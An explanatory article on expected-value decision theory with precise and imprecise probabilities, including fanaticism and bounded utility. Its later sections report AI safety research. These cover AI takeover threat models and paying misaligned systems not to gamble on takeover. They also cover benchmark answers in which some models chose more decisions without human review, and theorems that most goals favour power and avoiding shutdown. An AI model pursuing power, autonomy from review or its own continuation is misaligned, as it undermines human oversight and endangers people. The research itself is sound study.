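# Expected-value maximising agents with precise and imprecise probabilities

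## Expected value, known odds and unknown odds

In decision theory, an expected-value maximiser is an agent that rates each available action by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. It needs a probability for every outcome that matters to it, and in the standard theory each probability is one exact number. An agent with such probabilities is called precise. Many economists, statisticians and philosophers doubt that evidence always supports such exact numbers, and they have developed a rival model, the imprecise agent, whose beliefs are represented by a set of probability distributions with none singled out as the right one. How much the difference matters is disputed, especially when an action is drastic or hard to reverse, as it may be when a program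 can rewrite itself.

### Value, utility and credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (the agent is sure that the proposition is false) to 1 (the agent is sure that it is true). A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome: of two outcomes, it prefers the one with the higher number. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory has these two ingredients and a rule for combining them. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence that the action will lead there, and adds up the products:

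EU(action) = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here the x's are the outcomes, the p's are the credences and u is the utility function. Expected value is the same sum with amounts of some good, such as money, in place of the utilities.

Expected value and expected utility can rank actions differently. Suppose an agent can take $40 for certain or toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50, so an agent that maximises expected money tosses the coin. Now suppose a second agent's utility is the square root of the amount, so each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. The certain $40 has a utility of about 6.3, and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so this agent takes the $40. It has the same credences as the first agent and follows the same rule, but has a different utility function. When utility is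 linear in the good, so that twice the amount is worth twice as much to the agent, expected value and expected utility always rank actions the same way.

An agent's utilities are usually measured through its choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative distances between utilities are not. Because utilities are measured this way, they already reflect the agent's caution about winning and losing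 amounts of a good, and taking the expected value adds no further caution.

### What Savage proved

None of this explains why an agent should care about a weighted average, or where its credences come from. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage offered an answer to both questions that started from preferences alone. In his framework, an act is a list of consequences, one for each way the world might be. For instance, cracking one more egg into an omelette is the act that yields a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage laid down seven axioms for an agent's preferences among such acts, and four ideas in them matter most here.

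- Completeness: for any two acts, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: no consequence is so good or so bad that it swamps every difference in probability.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequence in some circumstance, that circumstance has no bearing on which of the two the agent prefers.

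Savage proved that any agent whose preferences obey all his axioms chooses as though it were maximising expected utility, with one utility function (up to the choice of zero and unit) and exactly one probability function. He derived precise credences from the axioms rather than assuming them, so anyone who accepts every axiom as a requirement of rationality must also accept that a rational agent has precise credences.

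The theorem constrains how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what the agent wants or whether its credences fit the evidence. It guarantees that suitable probabilities and utilities exist, but the agent doesn't have to calculate with them. Decision theorists disagree over whether these numbers describe real beliefs and desires or just conveniently summarise choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of decision theory, many philosophers also deny that rationality requires completeness, one of the theorem's axioms. For example, it is debatable whether a rational agent must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people live to sixty. If it need not, the case for a single probability function loses one of its supports.

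### Ellsberg's urn

The most famous criticism of Savage's axioms is Daniel Ellsberg's. It builds on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a roulette wheel, and uncertainty where they are not. Ellsberg called the second kind ambiguity, which is now the usual term.

His example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent has to choose first between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

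| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. The preferred bets are attractive because their probabilities of winning are known, 1/3 for bet 1 and 2/3 for bet 4. The probability of winning might be anything from 0 to 2/3 for bet 2, and anything from 1/3 to 1 for bet 3.

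No precise agent that maximises expected utility can choose in this way. Let r, b and y be its credences in red, black and yellow. If it prefers bet 1 to bet 2, it must think red more probable than black, so r > b. If it prefers bet 4 to bet 3, then b + y > r + y, and subtracting y from both sides gives b > r. No credences satisfy both inequalities. Risk aversion of the square-root kind, or any other unusual utility function, can't explain the choices either, because the bets have only two possible prizes, and any agent that prefers $100 to nothing will want the better chance of $100. The choices violate the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on yellow, as do bets 3 and 4, and the two pairs differ only in what they pay on yellow.

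Savage could reply that people make these choices by mistake and would correct them on reflection. But Ellsberg had put the problem to some of the leading decision theorists of the day and given them time to think, and several of them, including Savage himself, kept to the choices that violated his axioms. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) therefore described such behaviour as deliberate and orderly, even though no probabilities fit it. So small a group cannot show how common the pattern is. Many later experiments have found it, though some suggest that it is rarer than people tend to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also reports a deflationary reading by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who argue that people treat the urn like a bet from a stranger who may well have rigged it. An agent with that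 suspicion can make Ellsberg's choices and still have precise credences, because it thinks the contents of the urn depend on which bet it accepts. The example therefore leaves open whether the common choices are wise, but it does show that if the urn is honest and the choices are reasonable, a single probability function cannot account for them.

### Sets of probabilities

The imprecise model replaces the single probability function with a credal set, which contains every probability distribution the agent has not ruled out. For the urn, these are all the distributions that give red 1/3, black some number b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b. The set is often pictured as a committee in which each member has precise credences and the members' opinions together are the agent's state of belief. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by the ordinary rules of probability.

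Each action now has a set of expected utilities, one for each distribution. If the $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility is exactly 1/3 for bet 1 and 2/3 for bet 4, but ranges from 0 to 2/3 for bet 2 and from 1/3 to 1 for bet 3. An agent that compares the lowest expected utility of each bet will prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, as Ellsberg's subjects did. Comparing the highest reverses both preferences. These are two of several rules for choosing between such ranges.

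A set of distributions keeps information that a separate range for each colour loses. If we knew only that black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, we couldn't work out that black-or-yellow has a probability of exactly 2/3. The set keeps this information because the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3 in every distribution in it.

Credal sets can also be derived from axioms about preferences, in the style of Savage. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which had circulated since 1986, the economist Truman Bewley (2002) kept most of the standard axioms but dropped completeness. The result is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. The set shrinks to a single distribution exactly when the preferences are complete. Bewley thought this explained why people constantly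 disagree about probabilities but seldom bet on them. Two precise agents who disagree about the probability of an event can always find odds at which both would want to bet with each other. Two of Bewley's agents, however, will bet only if the lowest probability one assigns to the event is above the highest the other assigns.

Philosophers tend to start from evidence instead. One coin, for example, has come up heads in about half of many tosses, while another has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. A precise agent will probably have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both, but these credences don't reflect that the agent knows a good deal about the first coin and nothing about the second. An imprecise agent can have a credence of 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers who developed the approach, argued that declining to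 name a number need not be a sign of confusion. It may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, he wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

### A probability over probabilities

A defender of precision has an obvious answer to the two coins, which is to give the agent credences about the bias itself. For example, the agent might think every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a second-order probability, a probability distribution over probability distributions. People often confuse it with a credal set, but a credal set doesn't assign weights to the probabilities in it. With weights, the agent can average the probabilities into a single number.

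Suppose the agent thinks each possible number of black balls in the urn, from 0 to 60, is equally likely. The average is 30, so its credence in black is 30/90 = 1/3, the same as its credence in red. It is therefore indifferent between bets 1 and 2, and between bets 3 and 4. If it instead gives enough weight to the lower numbers to bring the average below 30, it will prefer bet 1 to bet 2, but then it must also prefer bet 3 to bet 4. Whatever weights it uses, the agent ends up with a single value for each of r, b and y, so it still cannot show Ellsberg's pattern.

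Second-order probabilities affect how an agent learns. If an agent gives equal weight to every possible bias of the untested coin and then sees it land heads once, its credence in heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For a coin that it knows to be fair, its credence stays at 1/2. Some precise theorists say that the agent's attitudes to the two coins differ only in resilience, the degree to which a credence holds firm under new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities accepts that resilience captures the contrast but denies that it can justify a preference for betting on the familiar coin. A decision rule could assign lower value to bets that rely on less resilient credences, but an agent that followed it would no longer be maximising expected utility, and so would depart from the orthodox theory just as an agent with a credal set does.

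### Keeping or rewriting the program

The same contrast arises for a program that can change itself. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its future policy, goals or way of deciding. For example, an agent might have to choose between keeping its present program, which has a certain utility of 60, and rewriting it, which has a utility of 100 if the rewrite works and 0 if it fails.

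If p is the agent's credence that the rewrite will work, rewriting has an expected utility of 100p, which is higher than that of keeping whenever p is above 0.6. A precise agent with a credence of 0.65 values the rewrite at 65 and goes ahead, even though it thinks there is a 35 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. If its credence were 0.59, it would not rewrite.

An imprecise agent might instead have credences from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected value of the rewrite then ranges from 50 to 80, and the certain 60 from keeping the present program lies inside that range. Rewriting is better under some distributions in the credal set and keeping is better under others, so maximising expected value doesn't settle the choice. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would keep its present program if that option became slightly better, say worth 61 instead of 60. The imprecise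 agent would still be undecided at 61, or at 70, because which option is better depends on the distribution until the value of keeping rises to 80 or falls to 50.

If the agent put equal weight on every credence between 0.5 and 0.8, the average would be 0.65 and the rewrite would be worth 65 again. The agent would then be the same as the precise agent in the earlier case, except that it got its credence by averaging.

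### Curved utilities, loose credences and bad reasoning

An agent may turn down the rewrite even if its credences are precise. Suppose that 0, 60 and 100 are amounts of some good rather than utilities, and that the agent's utility is the square root of the amount. Keeping its program then has a utility of about 7.75, while the rewrite, at a credence of 0.65, has an expected utility of 6.5, so the agent keeps its program. It would rewrite only at a credence above roughly 0.775. If utility is instead the square of the amount, which gives large amounts extra weight, the agent breaks even at a credence of 0.36.

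The shape of an agent's utility function is independent of whether its credences are precise, so an agent can be cautious or bold with either kind of credence. With credences from 0.5 to 0.8, the square-root agent values the rewrite at between 5 and 8. That range includes 7.75, the value of keeping, so its credences also don't settle which option is better. For the agent with the squared utility function, keeping is worth 3,600 and rewriting is worth between 5,000 and 8,000, so every distribution in its credal set favours the rewrite.

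An agent can have precise credences and maximise expected utility, yet still reason badly. Suppose the agent has records of a hundred similar rewrites, of which 55 worked, but an arithmetic error gives it a credence of 0.65 that this one will work. It correctly maximises expected utility using that credence, but on its own evidence the rewrite is worth about 55, so it should have kept its program. Such limits in computation, knowledge or accuracy are called bounded rationality.

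Some philosophers treat imprecision as another such limit. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that real agents may fall short of it only because they cannot do all the reasoning required. Levi and others reply that even an agent with unlimited computing power would lack a precise probability wherever its evidence fails to supply one. On Schoenfield's view, enough further computation would shrink the agent's range of 0.5 to 0.8 to a single number, whereas on Levi's view the agent could not improve on that range until somebody ran more tests on the rewrite.

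## When expected value favours an extreme gamble

A precise agent may rewrite its program despite a sizeable chance of ending up with nothing. A common worry is that such agents will go further and risk everything they have, given enough bets or a large enough prize. This worry assumes that the agent has exact credences, that its utility rises in proportion to some good without limit, and that it faces a gamble with a large enough prize for its odds. Of these assumptions, exact credences matter least.

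### Staking everything at 51 per cent

Suppose an agent can bet any share of its money, ten times in a row. Each time, it doubles its stake with probability 0.51 and loses it with probability 0.49. If the agent's utility is linear in money, a dollar staked has an expected value of 2 × 0.51 = $1.02, while a dollar kept is worth $1, so the agent stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, its expected holding is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times its starting money. But it has anything left only if it wins all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 per cent. The whole expected value comes from that case, in which it holds 1,024 times its starting money. After a hundred rounds, the expected holding is about 7.2 times the starting money, while the chance of having anything left is below one in 10²⁹.

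An agent with logarithmic utility refuses to play this way. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it won't accept any chance of losing everything. If it stakes a share f of its money, the expected change in its utility is

0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f)

and this is highest when f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The agent therefore stakes 2 per cent of its money in each round. Gamblers call this the Kelly stake, after the engineer John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Ten losses in a row would still leave the agent with about 82 per cent of its money. The price of this safety is an expected gain of only about 0.4 per cent over the ten rounds.

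An agent with square-root utility would stake about 4 per cent. All three agents have the same exact credence of 0.51 and maximise expected utility, so the linear agent's ruin is due to its utility function. Replacing its exact credence with a credal set need not help. If its credences in winning run from 0.505 to 0.53, staking everything still has the highest expected value under every distribution in the set. The range would have to extend below 0.5 for any distribution to favour staking less.

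### Caution that no utility curve captures

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare three bets whose payoffs are already amounts of utility:

- a fair coin that wins 10 or loses 1;
- a fair coin that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001;
- a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5,500,000, with a loss of 1 otherwise.

Each bet has an expected utility of 4.5, allowing for rounding, so a maximiser is indifferent between them. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that nearly everyone would care about the differences. An orthodox theorist can reply that if someone dreads losing the second bet, the utilities should already include that dread.

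That answer fails for some choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Let the utility of nothing be 0. The first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no utilities satisfy both. People know all the odds, so these choices don't involve ambiguity.

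Some theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, allow for such choices by letting an agent give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. An agent that follows Buchak's theory can have exact credences and linear utility and still refuse to stake everything at 51 per cent, because it isn't maximising expected utility.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

An agent with linear utility would also give up a sure gain worth 100 for a one-in-a-billion chance of anything worth more than 100 billion. Its preferences fit what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better.

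The oldest example is the St. Petersburg game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on. The chance halves at each step while the prize doubles, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. An agent that maximises expected money would pay any finite price to play, although it would win more than $1,000 only about once in 512 games. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility, which makes the game worth a sure $4 to a player with no other money. But if the casino paid e^(2ⁿ) dollars for heads on toss n, the logarithm of the prize would double at each step and the expected utility would be infinite again. Only an upper limit on the agent's utility keeps expected utility finite in every game of this kind.

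In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people. The agent thinks this is almost certainly false. But if it has a credence of even one in a trillion that the threat is real, the stranger can name enough victims that paying him has the higher expected value.

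The outcome depends largely on whether the agent's credence in the threat shrinks as the number of people threatened grows. If a threat to twice as many people is always less than half as believable, the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. In the discussion under *Anti-Pascaline agent*, a 2015 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, one commenter objects that this only points towards a solution until somebody can calculate how fast the credence should fall. Another argues that an agent with unbounded utility wouldn't pay the mugger anyway, because it could find better ways to pursue a vast payoff than handing money to a stranger. Such an agent would still devote itself to long shots.

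### The price of rejecting fanaticism

Fanaticism looks like a defect, but the alternatives also have defects. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, which seems well worth accepting. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 10,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of living an unimaginably long time, and will almost certainly die at once.

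A theory of choice can treat these trades in three ways. It can recommend every trade and the final result, which is fanaticism. It can recommend against some trade, and so against an enormous gain that carries a tiny extra risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or it can recommend each trade but not the series as a whole, which violates transitivity.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* adds an argument about facts the agent cannot change. Suppose an agent prefers a sure good to a long shot, and is unsure how much value the lives of some ancient people contained. If its uncertainty is wide enough, adding that unknown amount to both options can make the long shot more likely than the sure good to reach any given total. The agent should then take the long shot. But if historians settled the question, it would go back to preferring the sure good, whatever they found. Its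 choice would depend on irrelevant ancient history, and it would be acting against a preference it knows it would have if it were better informed.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Russell replies that the principle behind this argument conflicts with fanaticism itself. The principle is that an agent should prefer an option now if it would prefer that option whatever it learned. Suppose a fanatical agent has a sealed envelope containing its winnings from a St. Petersburg game. Whatever finite sum it found inside, the agent would pay a dollar to swap the money for a new game. By the principle, it should therefore pay to swap before opening the envelope. But at that point the envelope and the new game offer the same chances of the same winnings, so the agent would be paying a dollar for nothing. Wilkinson's argument still works if the principle covers only gambles with finitely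 many outcomes, but its defenders then have to explain why the principle should hold for those gambles and fail for the rest.

### Bounded utility and trimmed gambles

An agent with a bounded utility function avoids fanaticism. The mathematician Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that any agent that obeys all of Savage's axioms has such a function, so Savage's theorem, which supports exact credences, also rules out fanaticism.

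The drawback of bounding utility is that it makes an agent timid. Suppose an agent's utility from saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. Saving a million lives for certain has a utility of just over 0.999, so the agent prefers it to a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number, even everyone who will ever live. A higher bound would move the problem to larger numbers, but would also let Pascal's mugger make more tempting offers. A commenter on Armstrong's post complains that a low bound rules out gains that some people value very highly, such as humanity's spread beyond the Earth, and that nobody can say where the bound should be.

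Armstrong's own proposal sets the limits by probability. His agent starts with an unbounded utility function and a small probability ε, say one in a thousand. For each policy it could follow from now on, the agent finds the utility level that it has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching, and treats anything better as worth only that much. It limits the utility of the worst outcomes in the same way, then chooses the policy with the highest resulting expected utility.

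Because this agent judges whole policies, it takes account of small chances that add up. It would turn down a single cheap coupon with a 0.075 per cent chance of a prize, but would buy two, since together they give it a chance of about 0.15 per cent. A program that applied the same rule to each purchase separately would buy neither. To get both coupons, an agent that delegated the shopping would have to give the program a lower threshold than its own. Armstrong shows that other situations call for a higher threshold, or for the same one.

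A critic in the discussion worries that a self-driving car that ignored risks below one in 10,000 would keep overtaking into oncoming traffic until it crashed. This is a fair objection if the car assesses each manoeuvre separately, but not if it assesses all its driving together, since a crash then becomes likely. A deeper objection is that an agent unwilling to make sacrifices for a small chance of an outcome doesn't value that outcome as highly as its utility function implies, and needs a different utility function. Armstrong answers that people's values are firm about everyday events and tentative about extreme ones, so his rule stays close to a simple utility function and departs from it only where Pascal's mugging becomes possible.

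### When there is no expected value

Sometimes an agent has an exact credence in every outcome and still can't work out an expected value. The standard example is the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. As in the St. Petersburg game, a coin lands heads for the first time on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, but now the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, as a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. The expected value should be the sum

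1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the running total approaches about 0.69. If the agent instead adds two gains for every loss, the total approaches about 1.04, and a suitable order can make it approach any number. Nothing about the game makes one order correct. The game therefore has no expected value, and the agent cannot use expected value theory to rank it against any other option.

*The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that actual moral choices are like this. Wilkinson considers someone who thinks that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, and that the best option has the highest expected total. If this person gives any probability above zero to a Pasadena game with moral stakes at some point in the future, every option they have also has an undefined expectation. Because a person might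 reasonably claim to know that no such game will ever take place, Wilkinson relies instead on an argument based on how human civilisation might spread and multiply after our evidence runs out. He concludes that our evidence supports a distribution over the value of the future that no earlier extension of expected value theory can handle.

If he is right, a precise agent that maximises total value can't rank any option above another, or even rank an option as equal to an exact copy of itself, so it has no reason either to gamble everything or to refuse. Wilkinson finds this absurd and considers two remedies. The agent could become sensitive to risk, for example through a suitably curved utility function, or it could adopt his new rule, which extends expected value theory and stays neutral towards risk. He counts the problem as a surprising argument for risk aversion, though he thinks his rule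 makes risk aversion unnecessary.

### Paying AI systems not to gamble

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose curved utility as a safety measure for AI. They consider an AI system that has acquired goals its developers did not intend. The system can cooperate with people in return for payment or try to take over the world. It thinks a takeover attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing.

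If its utility is linear in resources, the attempt is worth as much to it as half the universe, and nobody can outbid that with a smaller share. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AI systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets its degree of risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because an agent with this function accepts and rejects the same bets however rich it is. Its utility never exceeds 1, so a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe is never worth more than 0.5. When α is 0.01, $394 has a utility of about 0.98, and even a 51 per cent chance of receiving it is worth slightly more than 0.5. The table shows the payment that would tip the balance towards cooperation.

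| Utility function | If the system is sure of payment | If it thinks payment 51% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | More than 50% of the universe | More than 98% of the universe |
| α = 0.000001 | About $693,000 | About $3.9 million |
| α = 0.01 | About $69 | About $394 |

The $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day if the system discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. The method works only if the system assigns a higher probability to being paid for cooperating than to succeeding in a takeover. If q is the probability of payment and s the probability of success, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(q/(q − s)), which grows without limit as s approaches q.

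A very powerful system might be almost certain that a takeover would succeed, in which case no payment would be enough to deter it. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect weaker and less confident systems to come first. Developers could pay those systems to reveal their real goals or to do safety research. Thornley and MacAskill answer the objection that payments would fund a takeover by saying that the sums are tiny compared with the power such systems will have anyway. They also doubt that developers could stop a system from wanting resources at all, since resources help with almost any goal.

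Too much risk aversion would also cause problems. With α at 0.1, a system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The target level of risk aversion therefore has to be moderate, although the table suggests that the target range can be broad.

A more serious difficulty is that this utility function has an upper limit but no lower one. With α at 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units outweighs a near-certain gain of any size. Risk aversion can therefore also lead to extreme action. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a system with this attitude that cared only about human welfare might disobey instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct, to prevent a slight risk of a still worse future. They reply that a paid system could use its earnings to reduce the harm from a catastrophe, which will often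 make cooperation its better choice. They admit that this reply fails where an instruction multiplies a very small risk many times over, and they advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

Thornley and MacAskill find it unwise to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, but they see nothing that would lead a clever system to reason its way out of this preference. An agent with this utility function still maximises expected utility. If it dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes taking all of them together, so repetition gives it no reason to become bolder.

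### How language models treat gambles

Recent language models seem closer to linear utility than older ones. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between various sure amounts and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the flip as worth about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 about 9.3. GPT-5.6 reached 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on the test's scale. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. As evidence, they found that early models came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning.

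The models were less consistent when the stakes or the setting changed. As the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to accepting a guaranteed amount about 8 per cent below the expected value. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the discount rose from about 5 to 15 per cent. In another test, each model had to imagine being an AI system choosing how many of its decisions it could make without human review. The gamble gave it either 80 or 10 in every 100, an average of 45. In sample answers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because 45 was more, whereas Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 and argued that autonomy was the wrong thing to maximise. All these gambles were hypothetical and had even odds, so they don't show whether any model would accept a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

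Training can make models more cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, wrote first-person descriptions of a character with α at 0.01. They then trained four open models, with between 9 and 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they always had the description in view. This training included no menus of gambles with numerical odds. The team compared these models with versions trained directly on such menus using Kristina Zhang and colleagues' methods. When the test format changed, for instance when words like "likely" replaced numbers, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for the menu-trained versions. On the two Gemma models, menu training did as well or better.

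Dhoot and colleagues also report that Zhang's team found only partial transfer from small stakes to astronomical ones, and a takeover attempt would have astronomical stakes. As side effects of the character training, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the intended threshold, and all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

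## Whether most goals favour power and self-preservation

Whether an agent stakes everything on a 51 per cent chance of winning depends on what it wants, since an agent with linear utility does and one with logarithmic utility doesn't. Other extreme actions might appeal to agents with almost any goal. Whether an agent wants to cure a disease or make paperclips, it is more likely to succeed if it survives, has plenty of resources and keeps its present aims. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 therefore suggested that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, and many treat power as the intermediate goal that includes the others.

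### Useful things and things worth pursuing

In Bostrom's version of the thesis, certain things, such as survival and resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, denies that this follows. He gives the example that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail.

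Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe need a still stronger claim. As Thorstad (2026) states it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Few people dispute the weak thesis that power is useful for many goals. The strong thesis is that capable agents will seek power over people. To illustrate the difference, Thorstad writes that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

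### Counting goals on a small tree

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of how often the best course of action involves gaining power. One of their examples was the video game Pac-Man. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reduced the game to a tree with three endings. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which ending has which utility.

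| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Survival is the better choice in four of the six cases, even if the player has no special desire to live. More endings lie to the right, so his favourite is more often among them.

The general theorem applies to an agent that moves among a finite number of states. The agent knows the probability that each action will lead to each state, and its reward at each step depends only on the state it is in. It follows an optimal policy, which earns the highest possible total reward, usually with a discount for later rewards. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of this environment, and one part contains a copy of the other plus further options. If we shuffle any assignment of rewards to states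 in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the larger part as the smaller. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions also favour avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result the agent could achieve from there:

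POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the highest total reward available from state s, R(s) is the initial reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

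Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal. Their condition is that whenever some setting of the agent's goals leads it to the smaller set of endings, swapping the utilities of certain endings would lead it to the larger set. In the Pac-Man tree, each setting that favours death turns into two that favour survival, because the ghost's utility can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's. Survival is therefore favoured at least twice as often as death. A player that always goes left fails the condition, but one that picks an ending at random meets it, so an agent can "tend to seek power" in this sense without wanting anything.

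The original theorem assumes exact probabilities for the results of every action, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Each path in the Pac-Man tree leads to one ending with certainty, so an agent with a credal set would choose as a precise agent does. Turner and Tadepalli's condition also doesn't involve credences or expected utility, so an imprecise agent can meet it in more complicated cases too.

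### Desires drawn at random

In the Pac-Man tree, the player cares only about where he ends up. Gallow thinks this leaves out too much, since an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. In his model, an agent can care about every detail of how the world might go, including what it does. He treats the utility of each way the world might go as an independent random draw. All the draws have the same average and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. The agent then takes the act with the highest expected utility.

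In a one-off choice between any two acts, such as seizing resources and leaving them alone, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. But with three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the agent's first choice.

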